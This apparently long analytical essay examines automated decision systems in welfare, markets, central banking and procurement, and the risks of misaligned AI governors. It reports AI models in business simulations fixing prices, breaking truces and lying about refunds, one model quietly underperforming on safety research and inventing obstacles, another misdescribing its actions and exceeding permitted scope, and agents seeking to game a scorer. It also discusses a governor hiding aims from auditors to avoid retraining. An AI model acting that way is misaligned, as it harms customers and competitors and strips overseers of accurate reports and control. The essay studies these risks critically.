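As in Australia, people inside and outside the government had warned of the problem years earlier. A lawyer at the tax authority advised in 2017 that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act. The National Ombudsman reached a similar conclusion about 232 families that August. The all-or-nothing approach lasted until October 2019, when the highest administrative court, which had upheld it for years, changed its interpretation of the law. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), criticised the government, parliament and the administrative courts, and the cabinet resigned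 the next month.

### How much was the software's fault?

These cases are imperfect evidence about modern AI. The American court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", and the Royal Commission described Robodebt's automation as "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Only the Dutch system learned from data, and it didn't make the final decision. A clerk with a calculator could have averaged incomes as Robodebt did and harmed each person she dealt with just as much.

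People also chose the policies. Australian ministers wanted savings and a crackdown on welfare cheats, Michigan's agency wrote the rules that its contractor programmed, and Dutch judges upheld the all-or-nothing approach. Better software would not have changed these decisions. Automation cut the cost of applying the policies to hundreds of thousands of people, and removed many of the chances for an employee to pick up the phone and discover that a claimant had worked for only half the year.

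The institutional parts of the failure could recur with a language model in charge. An agency can still demand that people prove their innocence, collect money while they are appealing, and send complaints back to the system that caused them. The Royal Commission's recommendations address several of these problems by calling for a clear route to review, an independent body to audit automated decisions, and a pause on recovery while a person disputes the debt, unless the law expressly allows it to continue.

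Its recommendation to publish rules and algorithms would help less with a language model. An accountant could spot the flaw in income averaging within a few minutes of reading the rule. A language model's weights contain no readable rule like this, and a flaw might affect only people who describe their work in an unusual way. The model's errors can also be less uniform. An earlier experiment on legal interpretation found that a small change in the format of a question can change the answer. Two people with the same problem might then get different results, making it harder for them to recognise that they have the same complaint.

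A language model would have one advantage over MiDAS, the ability to read an explanation. If a claimant writes that she stopped work in June and attaches a final payslip, a good model could infer that the average is misleading and ask her employer for weekly figures. Whether it did so would depend on its instructions and on whether the agency let it depart from the rule.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

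An agency might try to reduce shared error by using several models from different companies and going with the majority. If three models each make mistakes in 2% of cases and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in about 0.12% of cases, or 118 times in 100,000 decisions instead of 2,000. But if half of each model's errors are ones that all three make together, the majority is wrong about 1,030 times, so using three models removes only about half the errors.

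Research suggests the second assumption is closer to the truth. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong options and the models picked among them at random, they would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies and designs.

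*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. An agency that upgrades all its models may therefore get fewer errors overall, but a larger share of those that remain will be missed by every other model.

The models' agreement on test questions may not carry over to benefit claims, and some of it may come from faulty answer keys that mark correct answers as wrong. A committee of models can help considerably, as it did against attacks on AI judges, but more than a quarter of those attacks could still succeed against a committee of five.

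Adding more models offers the least protection when the error is in the rule they all apply. If an agency has five models spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights, all five may do the arithmetic correctly and still produce the same false debt for a woman who lost her job in June.

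## How automatic rules can destabilise a market

In a market, an automatic rule can turn a small error into a huge one, because people react to each decision and the next decision depends on prices that the last one moved. Robodebt's errors did not grow in this way, because a false demand did not change what anyone had earned and so did not make the next calculation worse.

Engineers call this kind of system a feedback controller. It measures something, compares the result with a target, acts on the difference, and measures again. A thermostat does this with room temperature. An AI governor does it with prices or some measure of risk when it sets the interest rate on a lending platform or the collateral that borrowers must post.

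### A small model

Suppose a governor's target for a token is $1.00 and the token trades at $1.10. Call the deviation x, here 10 cents. At each step the governor sells or buys enough to remove a fraction k of the deviation, so the next deviation is

x(t+1) = x(t) − k × x(t) = (1 − k) × x(t).

If k is 0.5, the deviation halves at every step. If k is 1.5, the governor overcorrects and the price lands 5 cents below the target, then 2.5 cents above it, but each swing is smaller than the last. If k is more than 2, each swing is larger than the last. The price therefore settles only if k is between 0 and 2.

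Now suppose the governor's data arrive one step late, so that it corrects the previous deviation instead of the current one:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k × x(t−1).

The price now settles only for k between 0 and 1. The table shows the deviation in cents after a 10-cent shock.

| Step | Fresh data, k = 1.5 | Fresh data, k = 2.5 | Late data, k = 0.5 | Late data, k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
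| 1 | −5 | −15 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 5 | −5 |
| 3 | −1.3 | −33.8 | 0 | −20 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 50.6 | −2.5 | −12.5 |
| 5 | −0.3 | −75.9 | −2.5 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 113.9 | −1.3 | 36.3 |

A governor with k = 1.5 stabilises the market if its data are current and destabilises it if they are one step old. In the last column, the price is already 5 cents too low at step 2, but the governor is still responding to step 1, when the price was 10 cents too high, so it sells more. To keep the market stable, k must stay below about 0.62 with data two steps old, and below about 0.15 with data ten steps old.

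If a treasurer takes one time step to approve each correction, the delay has the same effect as late data. Human review can make a single payment safer, but it can also make a price rule less stable unless someone reduces the size of the rule's corrections.

The model leaves out traders who anticipate the governor and sell today if they expect it to sell tomorrow. It also leaves out the risk that the governor runs out of money. Most important, it assumes that each correction pushes the price in the right direction. If a rule sells when the price falls, k is effectively negative. With k = −0.2, a price 10 cents too low is 12 cents too low at the next step, then 14.4 cents, and the error keeps growing.

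### Terra, May 2022

Terra was a blockchain with two linked tokens. One, UST, was a stablecoin, a token designed to hold a fixed price, in this case one dollar. The price of the other, LUNA, could move freely. Terra's software let anyone exchange one UST for a dollar's worth of newly created LUNA, or the other way round. If UST slipped to 98 cents, a trader could buy one, swap it for a dollar's worth of LUNA, sell the LUNA and keep two cents. Each such swap destroyed a UST, and the shrinking supply was supposed to bring the price back to a dollar.

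This worked only if somebody bought the new LUNA. In early May 2022 there were about 350 million LUNA, worth roughly $80 each, and more than 18 billion UST. At a LUNA price of $80, redeeming 1 billion UST creates 12.5 million LUNA, which adds less than 4% to the supply. At $1, the same redemption creates 1 billion LUNA and nearly quadruples the supply. At one cent, it creates 100 billion. As LUNA's price fell, each redemption created more LUNA, which pushed the price down further.

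Large holders began to leave UST on 7 May, its price slipped, and others rushed to follow. A foundation that supported Terra spent most of its roughly $3 billion reserve, mainly bitcoin, defending the price. On 11 May Do Kwon, Terra's co-founder, backed a proposal to roughly quadruple the rate at which the software could redeem UST. He argued that UST could not recover until everyone who wanted to leave had left. In the model's terms, the proposal would strengthen a correction that had become the problem. By 13 May LUNA was worth a small fraction of a cent, its supply had reached about 6.5 trillion, and the two tokens together had lost roughly $40 billion in market value.

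A smarter governor probably could not have saved Terra by adjusting the speed of the swaps. Slower swaps would have kept people from getting out of UST, and faster ones would have wiped out LUNA's value sooner. UST amounted to a promise to pay $18 billion, backed only by a reserve and by LUNA, whose value depended on people believing the promise.

Terra also had a misleading track record. UST had lost its dollar peg once before, in May 2021, and Kwon credited the software with its recovery. When he pleaded guilty to fraud in 2025, he admitted concealing a trading firm's role in that recovery. A model trained on Terra's first two years would have learned that the rule worked.

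### The crash of 10 October 2025

Crypto exchanges offer contracts called perpetual futures, which let people bet on a price with mostly borrowed money. Chitra (2025), in *Autodeleveraging*, gives the example of a trader who puts up $1,000 to hold a position worth $10,000. A 10% fall would wipe out her $1,000, so the exchange's software forcibly closes, or liquidates, the position once the price has fallen 9%. If the price drops 12% before the software can sell, she has lost $1,200, and somebody else must cover the other $200.

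When an exchange liquidates a position to protect itself from a trader's losses, the forced sale lowers the price, which forces other traders' positions to close. On 10 October 2025 the US government announced large tariffs on Chinese imports, and prices fell sharply. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) reports that exchanges liquidated over $19 billion of positions in 24 hours, the most in the history of crypto. The traders' own losses were smaller, because this figure is the total size of the positions. CoinGape's *Binance to Compensate Users After Ethena's USDe Depeg During Crypto Market Crash* reports that nearly 1.7 million traders had positions liquidated.

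The best available measurement suggests that forced selling triggered more forced selling in shrinking rounds rather than in a runaway chain reaction. Hyperliquid, one of the largest venues involved, records every trade on a blockchain. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) uses those records to estimate how many dollars of further forced selling each dollar of forced selling caused. In the first half hour, a forced sale of $100 million lowered the price by about 0.33%, and a fall of that size triggered about $19.5 million of new forced sales. Those triggered about $3.8 million more, and so on, for a total of 100 / (1 − 0.195), or about $124 million, including the original sale.

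A ratio of 0.195 is far below 1, the level at which forced selling would sustain itself. The ratio stayed between about 0.03 and 0.2 in every period that Garcia Seuma examined. 88% of the forced selling happened in the first 30 minutes. Most of the damage on this exchange seems to have come from the initial shock hitting many heavily indebted traders at once, and feedback added perhaps a fifth or less.

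The ratio is low partly because Hyperliquid has a backstop, a fund that takes over failing positions so that they are not sold on the open market. It absorbed 63% of the forced selling, including $576 million of the $641 million in positions that the exchange had to close in the worst minute. Garcia Seuma predicts that exchanges without such a backstop would show stronger feedback. Testing that would be difficult because Binance, the largest exchange, has stopped publishing records of individual liquidations, as *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) notes. The estimate also leaves out any feedback between exchanges, where selling on one lowers the price on all the others, so it shows that one exchange with a strong backstop was stable by itself but not that the whole market was stable.

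The backstop passed losses on to winning traders. When liquidations fail to cover what losing traders owe, many exchanges use auto-deleveraging, in which software closes the positions of traders who are winning. Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes. A trader who owned bitcoin and had also bet against it as insurance could lose that insurance in the middle of the crash because the bet was making money. Chitra, who works at the crypto risk company Gauntlet, estimates that Hyperliquid's rule took between $45.0 million and $51.7 million more from winning traders than necessary.

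He also proves that no such rule can fully protect the exchange's solvency, its revenue and fairness to its traders at once. A better algorithm could have taken less from the winners, but somebody would still have to choose between these aims, and an AI governor given the job would need that choice made before the crash started.

Binance accepted USDe, a token designed to stay at $1, as collateral, and USDe fell as low as $0.66 there. A trader who had posted 100,000 USDe against an $80,000 debt suddenly seemed to have collateral worth only $66,000, and the software liquidated her position. Many coins appeared to trade far below the prices quoted elsewhere. The Mango attacker had to manipulate a price to get a similar result, but in a panic a thin market can produce a false price without manipulation.

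Binance's *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* denies that these tokens caused the crash. It says prices reached their lowest point between 21:20 and 21:21 UTC, and the tokens' severe drop came after 21:36. If that is right, the collateral rule hurt people after the worst of the selling was over. Binance paid about $283 million to the affected users. Two days later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025), it promised another $300 million for people whose positions it had liquidated. Binance could choose to do this because it had the money, but nobody could do the same for Terra's holders.

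### Two players that lost their own money

Knight Capital and Zillow also lost fortunes through automatic systems, but both were players. They traded under rules that other people had set.

On 1 August 2012 Knight, an American brokerage, started using new trading software that a technician had installed on only seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, the change revived an old program that no longer received feedback when its orders were filled, so it kept sending them. In 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks and lost over $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, later found that the system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before trading opened. It also found that Knight's engineers, trying to fix the problem, made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that had been working, which then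 began to fail in the same way.

Zillow, an American property website, used a machine-learning model to help price houses that it bought, repaired and resold. In November 2021 it announced that it would close this business, after writing down the value of its houses by $304 million in one quarter. The company blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices.

Even if the model's forecasts had been accurate on average, Zillow would have overpaid, because owners could choose which offers to accept. Suppose two houses are each worth $400,000, and Zillow offers the model's valuations of $420,000 for one and $380,000 for the other. The model's average error is zero, but the first owner sells and the second refuses, so Zillow overpays by $20,000 for the only house it buys. Press reports say that managers also raised offers above the model's figures to buy more houses, so the model's errors were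 not the only cause of the overpayment.

Only one of the four systems, Zillow's, used a learned model. Terra's swaps, the exchanges' liquidations and Knight's orders all followed instructions that programmers had written. These cases therefore provide little evidence of how well AI systems judge, but they do illustrate what happens when software controls money and its designers have misunderstood how people will respond.

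The Knight, Zillow and Terra cases also show why it matters whether a system takes part in a market or serves as one of its rules. Knight's and Zillow's losses fell mostly on their own shareholders, and each company had to stop when it could not afford to continue. Investors rescued Knight within days, and the stock market kept operating. Terra's holders had no comparable protection, because the faulty program was what gave their tokens value. If a state had used Zillow's model to set compensation for every house it bought compulsorily, the owner with the $380,000 valuation could not have refused.

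A large enough trader can still hurt people who never traded with it. Knight's orders moved the prices of dozens of stocks, and the exchanges cancelled its trades in only a few of them. The losses a market rule causes, though, have no natural limit and can spread across the whole market.

### An AI supervisor at the Bank of England

The largest job proposed for an AI governor in finance is supervising the banking system. VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence as a central banker* describes a hypothetical Bank of England Bot, or BoB, that gradually takes over the central bank's work. Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2022) give the full argument for worrying about such a system in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*.

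They divide financial supervision into two kinds. Microprudential supervision covers the daily conduct of individual firms, such as whether a bank has reported a loan correctly or a trader has exceeded her limit. They expect AI to do this well and cheaply, because the rules are mostly written down, similar cases recur constantly, and mistakes are found quickly. Macroprudential supervision is meant to prevent the collapse of the whole system, and they think AI could be dangerous there.

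BoB would have very few crises to learn from. A typical country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, has a systemic crisis about one year in 43. An AI trained on 43 years of a country's history would have a single example, and data from other countries would help less than one might hope, because each crisis differs in the ways that matter most. On 19 October 1987 the US stock market fell by about 23%. Daníelsson and colleagues put the global losses at over $3 trillion in today's money, with practically no effect on the wider economy. Before the crisis of 2008, the whole US market for subprime mortgages, loans to riskier borrowers, was worth less than $1.2 trillion. If half of the borrowers had defaulted and lenders had recovered half of what they were owed, the loss would have been under $300 billion. Yet the threat of those losses nearly brought down the financial system, because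 it revealed links between banks that almost nobody had known about. An AI that had learned from 1987 how large a loss the system could bear would have been tracking the size of losses, when the danger in 2008 came from those links.

More data about the past would not solve this, because banks respond to the supervisor. Suppose BoB notices that crises tend to follow rapid growth in one kind of loan, and it restricts that loan. Banks then get the same exposure through derivatives, contracts whose value depends on another asset. The loan figures now look safe, but the pattern BoB learned no longer predicts crises because BoB acted on it.

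The second problem is that BoB would be predictable. It has to monitor the entire system, while a bank needs only one loophole and can search for it by submitting slightly different reports. The usual defence, making responses partly random, suits a regulator poorly because it can't treat two identical banks differently on the basis of a random number, and a patient bank could learn the probabilities anyway. Human officials are somewhat harder to predict because they vary and can be deliberately vague about when they will step in.

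The third problem is trust. BoB might do an excellent job on 999 days out of 1,000, and its success would lead the Bank to give it more authority and spend less on alternatives. The 1,000th day would then bring conditions new to BoB. Daníelsson and colleagues illustrate the danger with EURISKO, a 1980s program that won a naval war game by sinking its own slowest ships to speed up the rest of the fleet, something a human admiral knows not to do without being told.

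This argument is partly out of date because it assumes that BoB would pursue one fixed objective and could not explain itself. Language models can revise a plan when someone raises a new consideration, and they can give reasons, though these may not be the real ones. The point about scarce data has better support. Garcia Seuma studied seven crypto crashes between 2022 and 2025 and found that neither earlier borrowing nor market fragility predicted how severe the crashes were, even though crypto markets publish far more data than banks do.

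The argument is weaker when it compares AI with people. Human supervisors also missed the danger in 2008, and Daníelsson and colleagues accept that people can't foresee such events either. They argue that people respond better after a surprise, because people can change their objectives, talk to other institutions and draw on historical knowledge. This is plausible, but they don't test it.

### The case for a faster supervisor

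A human response is useful only if it comes in time. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, about a quarter of its deposits. They were ready to withdraw another $100 billion the next morning, which left officials one night to decide what to do.

Two of BoB's three critics have since argued that people may be too slow. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, expect AI to shorten crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours. When a shock hits, each bank has to decide whether to hold its assets or sell them before others do. AI systems can make that decision almost instantly, and if they all have the same information, they may all decide to sell.

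A central bank could make banks less likely to sell in a panic by committing to lend automatically. Suppose several banks own bonds that will pay $100 if they wait. In a panic, the first bank to sell gets $95 and the last gets $70. A bank that expects the others to sell should sell first, and they all reason the same way. But suppose the central bank has promised to lend $90 against these bonds as soon as the market falls past a certain point. A bank that waits can then borrow $90 to meet its withdrawals and still collect $100 later, so it no longer has a reason to rush. If every bank believes the promise, the central bank may never have to lend anything.

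The best argument for giving an automatic system real authority in finance is probably that a frightened bank values a promised loan less if a committee must approve it first. The simplest version needs only a price, a threshold and a published rule, so it can work without AI. But traders who know the threshold can push the market towards it, and banks can take more risk because they expect the loan. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest setting collateral requirements in advance, along with haircuts, which limit loans to less than the collateral is worth.

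They also describe a more ambitious version, in which the central bank's AI asks the banks' own AI systems how they would react to various measures, simulates the results and then chooses one, either by itself or while a person watches. This would give the central bank information it now lacks, but it would also give each bank a reason to tune its system's answers, since a bank that appears close to selling might get more generous terms.

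The simulation would also have to contain the right kind of AI. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues compared algorithms that learn by trial and error with language models in the same financial setting in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026). The trial-and-error algorithms coordinated well but were prone to behaviour like a bank run. The language models did this less often, but their behaviour was varied and unpredictable. A central bank that tested its plans on only one kind could be unprepared for the other.

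Speed helps in the small model too, because fresher data make a stronger correction safe, but it does not help if the correction pushes the wrong way. Terra's software redeemed UST without human approval, and creating the last few trillion LUNA more slowly would have harmed nobody. The case for a fast supervisor is therefore strongest for lending to solvent banks against good collateral, where economists understand the effect reasonably well. It is much weaker for an AI that invents a new response to a new kind of crisis.

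### Official views and shared models

Central banks have mostly discussed banks' use of AI, not whether to give an AI authority over banks. In June 2026 Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, warned that AI could trigger dangerous financial crises and called for global rules modelled on nuclear non-proliferation treaties, according to The Next Web (2026). She also said 109 banks had gone through stress tests for AI-powered cyberattacks.

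In Arab News' *Central banks face AI-driven systemic risk*, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, describes the Bank's work with other countries' authorities to study whether AI agents might copy each other's behaviour and cause a sudden sell-off. Central Banking's *Haldane warns against blind trust in AIs* covers earlier research published by the Bank, in which its former chief economist Andy Haldane and two colleagues argued that AI systems should not supervise financial firms autonomously, although these systems outperform people at some tasks, such as processing large amounts of data quickly.

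Official advice tends to favour strengthening ordinary safeguards. In December 2025, a report from scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, recommended changes to capital and liquidity requirements, automatic trading halts and central banks' lending facilities. It also proposed labels for financial products that use AI (ESRB, 2025). The International Monetary Fund's stability report of October 2024 was more encouraging, noting that authorities could use AI to do their own jobs better.

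Dependence on a few suppliers is the concern these bodies share most widely. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the world's largest economies, listed it in 2024 among the main AI-related vulnerabilities, along with the risk that firms' trades become more alike. In October 2025 the board reported that authorities' efforts to monitor the use of AI were still at an early stage. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) finds similar worries in work by the OECD and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

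Some evidence points to concentration among AI suppliers. According to figures from Breeden cited in *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026), the top three suppliers provided 44% of the third-party AI models in use at UK financial firms in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. About 90% of the euro area's significant banks use AI in some form. These figures cover every use, including drafting letters and answering customers, so they don't show that many banks use the same model to decide when to sell bonds.

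Supervisors may end up depending on the same AI companies as the banks they oversee. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Danielsson (2026) expects most public and private institutions to run the same few models, and names the Bank of Korea as the exception among authorities because it runs its own platform on a domestic model. If large models tend to make the same mistakes, as they did on test questions, a supervisor that uses its model to check the banks' risk estimates may miss the errors the models share. A national model like the Bank of Korea's could be worth having even if it is less capable, because it might make different mistakes.

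## What happens when the governor has the wrong aims

A central bank that runs its own model may avoid the errors that other institutions' models share, but it can still do great harm if its model optimizes for the wrong goal. Misalignment can begin with a sensible performance target and doesn't require a machine that is hostile to people.

Suppose a transport ministry spends $400 million a year on resurfacing roads, through about 1,000 contracts. It wants safe roads that last, at a fair price. It puts an AI governor in charge of awarding the contracts and rewards the system for low prices and few complaints, results that would probably get a human official promoted.

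### From a purpose to a score

The ministry can reward only what it can measure soon enough. It knows the price on the day of the award, and it can count complaints over the next 90 days. It has to wait a decade to learn how long the road lasts, so the objective leaves out durability, which is much of what the ministry is paying for. Suppose one contractor asks $450,000 for a surface that will last 15 years, and another asks $300,000 for a thinner one that will last six. The governor picks the second and records a saving of $150,000, although that road costs $50,000 a year and the first would cost $30,000.

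The system then looks for ways to raise its score, and it may write the specifications as well as choose the winner. Suppose it scores each tender by the percentage saved against a price ceiling, minus ten points per complaint. An open tender attracts five bidders, saves 12% and leads to a complaint half the time, for an average score of 7. A tender with a specification so narrow that only two firms qualify saves 9% and leads to a complaint one time in ten, for an average of 8. Losing bidders are the ones who complain, and a narrow specification produces fewer of them, so the governor will learn to write narrow specifications even though nobody told it to restrict competition.

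A more capable system searches through more options, which can be good or bad. Suppose a tender design's score is its real value to the ministry plus a measurement error, and that the two are independent, each following a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1 million. If a system picks the highest scorer from ten designs, its expected score is about $2.2 million. If it picks from 1,000, the expected score is about $4.6 million. In both cases, half of the expected score is real value and half is error. The stronger system's score therefore overstates its design's value by about twice as much, but the design is also worth about twice as much to the ministry.

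The ministry is worse off when the choices that raise the error also lower the value, as laying thin asphalt does. A stronger search then finds more ways to save money on roads that will fall apart.

Contractors also adapt. In the ministry's old records, low bids may have come mostly from efficient firms, which made price a fair guide to quality. Once bids win almost entirely on price, a careful firm has to thin its asphalt or leave the market. A winner can also offer a losing bidder a subcontract in exchange for silence, which further reduces the number of complaints. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control.

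If the system only advised, a road engineer who remembered how thin asphalt looked after two winters could choose the other firm. When the system governs, its choice binds everyone, so the careful firm loses the contract and perhaps its business, and drivers get the worse road. Like the researchers who studied bail, the ministry never sees how the rejected option would have turned out. If it trains the next version of the governor on these awards, the records will contain more and more cheap roads and few durable ones to compare them with.

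### A simulated vending machine

Tests in which AI models run a business show what capable models may do when given a crude target. Andon Labs, which helped Anthropic run its office shop, created one such test, Vending-Bench. In the current version, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a simulated year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The agent orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to exploit it. The benchmark's headline score is the average over five runs.

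The agent starts with $500. Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000 on average, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500. In an "Arena" version, where several models run competing machines at the same location, Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.6 and two later Claude models created cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8's only misconduct of this kind was price-fixing, which it did less often. It also earned less than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, but its honesty may not have been the reason. Andon suspects that Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that it kept running out of working memory. Still, an institution that chose its governor by score alone would have preferred Opus 4.7, even though it lied.

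The improvement did not last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5, another Claude model, falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap at least that wide would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to form cartels.

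TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a still newer model, Opus 5, which broke 11 truces with its competitors, while a GPT model broke two and Kimi broke one. Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs. It recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later moved towards similar coordination.

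This last episode matters most for the road ministry because it suggests that a governor may need an explicit rule against restricting competition, even if it already knows that the law forbids it. Opus 5 seems to have known the law, but that knowledge did not reliably outweigh the target.

The models, however, were market participants with no authority over anyone. They were simply told to make money, and their simulated customers couldn't sue or call a newspaper. According to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, the models also knew that they were in a simulation. People bluff and break promises in board games without doing so at work, so these runs may overstate how dishonestly a model would treat real customers. Andon's co-founder nevertheless concluded that even the most advanced models can't be trusted to run real businesses without human supervision.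 If he is right, the case for supervising a governor is even stronger, because people can leave a dishonest shop more easily than a dishonest governor.

### Aims that nobody wrote down

A better score would help the ministry, but a system can learn the wrong aim even when the score is correct. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with CoinRun, a video game where the player must reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved it, the AI player still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it ran to the right-hand end and ignored the coin. The reward had always been for getting the coin, but "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour in training, so nothing had taught the system which one people meant.

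In another of these experiments, an AI player collected keys to open chests. It trained where keys were scarce, so picking up every key made sense. When researchers made keys plentiful, it kept collecting all of them, even though it could use only half.

Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and it could affect the road governor even if the ministry stopped counting complaints. Suppose veteran engineers rate 20,000 past contracts by how well the roads lasted, and the ministry trains the governor on their ratings. If nearly all of the durable roads came from three large firms, the governor may learn to favour large firms. Its ratings would match the engineers' on almost every past contract. They would differ only when a small firm with an excellent method submitted a bid, and the engineers might never look at that bid.

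The governor described so far isn't hiding anything, but a more capable one might. If a system has an unintended aim and understands that its developers would retrain it if they knew, it has a reason to behave well whenever they are watching. This is true for almost any aim, because an aim is easier to achieve if nobody changes it. Pierucci and colleagues cite tests in which models appeared to comply while pursuing other objectives, and evidence that models can act differently when they detect a test. They also cite work in which standard safety training failed to remove deceptive behaviour.

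Much of this evidence comes from artificial scenarios, some of which researchers designed to provoke bad behaviour. Pierucci and colleagues also cite a systematic review that found strong evidence of AI systems gaming their objectives and growing evidence of goal misgeneralisation, but no clear example of a system that deliberately sought power in the full sense. They suggest that the systems were probably not sophisticated enough yet. That may be true, but we would also see no examples if the theory were wrong, so their absence doesn't support either view.

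Several incidents in 2026 involved AI systems outside these experiments, though none of those systems was governing anything. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to want mainly to understand how an automated scorer would grade them, rather than to steal the answers.

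Whoever audits the awards and counts the complaints plays the scorer's role for a governor. A system that learns what its auditors look for can raise its score without building a better road. But METR's investigation did not cover how the agents' behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The agents were also taking a test of hacking skill, so the incident is weak evidence of how a model would behave in a procurement office.

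A less dramatic fault in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, may be more relevant to the ministry. According to Inc. Russia, the model quietly did less than it could on some AI safety research. It completed 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in safety scenarios, compared with 16% in scenarios about basic capabilities. It stopped work without saying so or cited invented obstacles when it should have refused openly. OpenAI found no evidence of deliberate sabotage, but it found that a grading tool scored silent refusals higher than open ones. Its engineers thought that safety training might have accidentally rewarded evasion.

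The governor could learn the same habit from the ministry's complaint target. A contractor whose bid is clearly rejected may appeal, but if she is told that her file is incomplete, she will look for the missing form instead. A governor that aims to keep complaints low therefore does better if it leaves unwelcome bids undecided.

In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, according to Rai (2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it described its own actions inaccurately. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do, without checking back.

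The same model was better at complex work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before it has finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope.

A governor would face this difficulty constantly. The ministry wants a system that keeps working when a register is offline or a bidder sends the wrong file. But the need for a minister's signature is also an obstacle to finishing the job, and a system that has learned to get past obstacles must distinguish those it should work around from those it should respect. The public evidence on GPT-6.1 consists of press reports about a company's internal tests, which is too little to show how often it would fail to make that distinction.

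### What a governor already holds

Arguments about misaligned AI often require the system to acquire money, access to important computers and people's cooperation before it can do serious damage, a step that sceptics find hard to believe. Theorists expect capable systems to seek these things because they are useful for almost any goal, but acquiring them is much harder than seeking them.

An AI governor receives resources and power when it is appointed. The road governor has a budget of $400 million and access to company records, and hundreds of contractors need its approval. Officials carry out its decisions because the law requires them to, so it doesn't have to trick or threaten anyone.

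A governor with the wrong aims could also protect its position without breaking a rule. If it runs all of the ministry's tenders, it will run the one to hire a firm to audit it and any tender to replace it. The ministry can have people run those tenders instead, but it would also have to think of less obvious contracts, such as the one for consultants who report on whether the system is working.

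An unusual decision by a capable governor may look like expertise. Suppose the ministry's engineers disagree with 50 of the governor's 1,000 contract awards in a year, and later checks show that it was right about 45 of them, or 90%. The engineers will reasonably start to trust it over their own judgement. If it also steers two awards to serve an aim of its own, the engineers object to 52 awards and the governor is right about 45, or 87%. That drop is well within normal yearly variation, even if those two contracts were the largest of the year.

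The usual protection is to make officials explain themselves. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, point out that legal standards for delegating power, giving reasons and reviewing decisions in court remain tied to human officials. They also argue that some advanced AI systems have become centres of power alongside states and companies. That claim seems too strong for a system that a ministry can still switch off. But the law does have a gap, because a model's stated reasons, as Posner warned, may not be what drove the award. People can also lose control of a transparent governor if they come to depend on it too much to overrule it.

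### AI that is loyal to a few people

A governor can be dangerous because it does exactly what its principal intends. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group might use AI to seize power. The paper starts from the fact that even a dictator has always needed many other people, such as soldiers to follow his orders and clerks to process them. Any of these people can refuse, stall or warn somebody. If AI systems loyal to him alone could do the work, he would no longer need the people who might refuse.

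Refusal can matter a great deal, as it did in South Korea. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament, but legislators got in and voted to end it within hours. The Constitutional Court later partly credited this to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. An AI system trained for loyalty and persistence would presumably have carried out the same orders fully.

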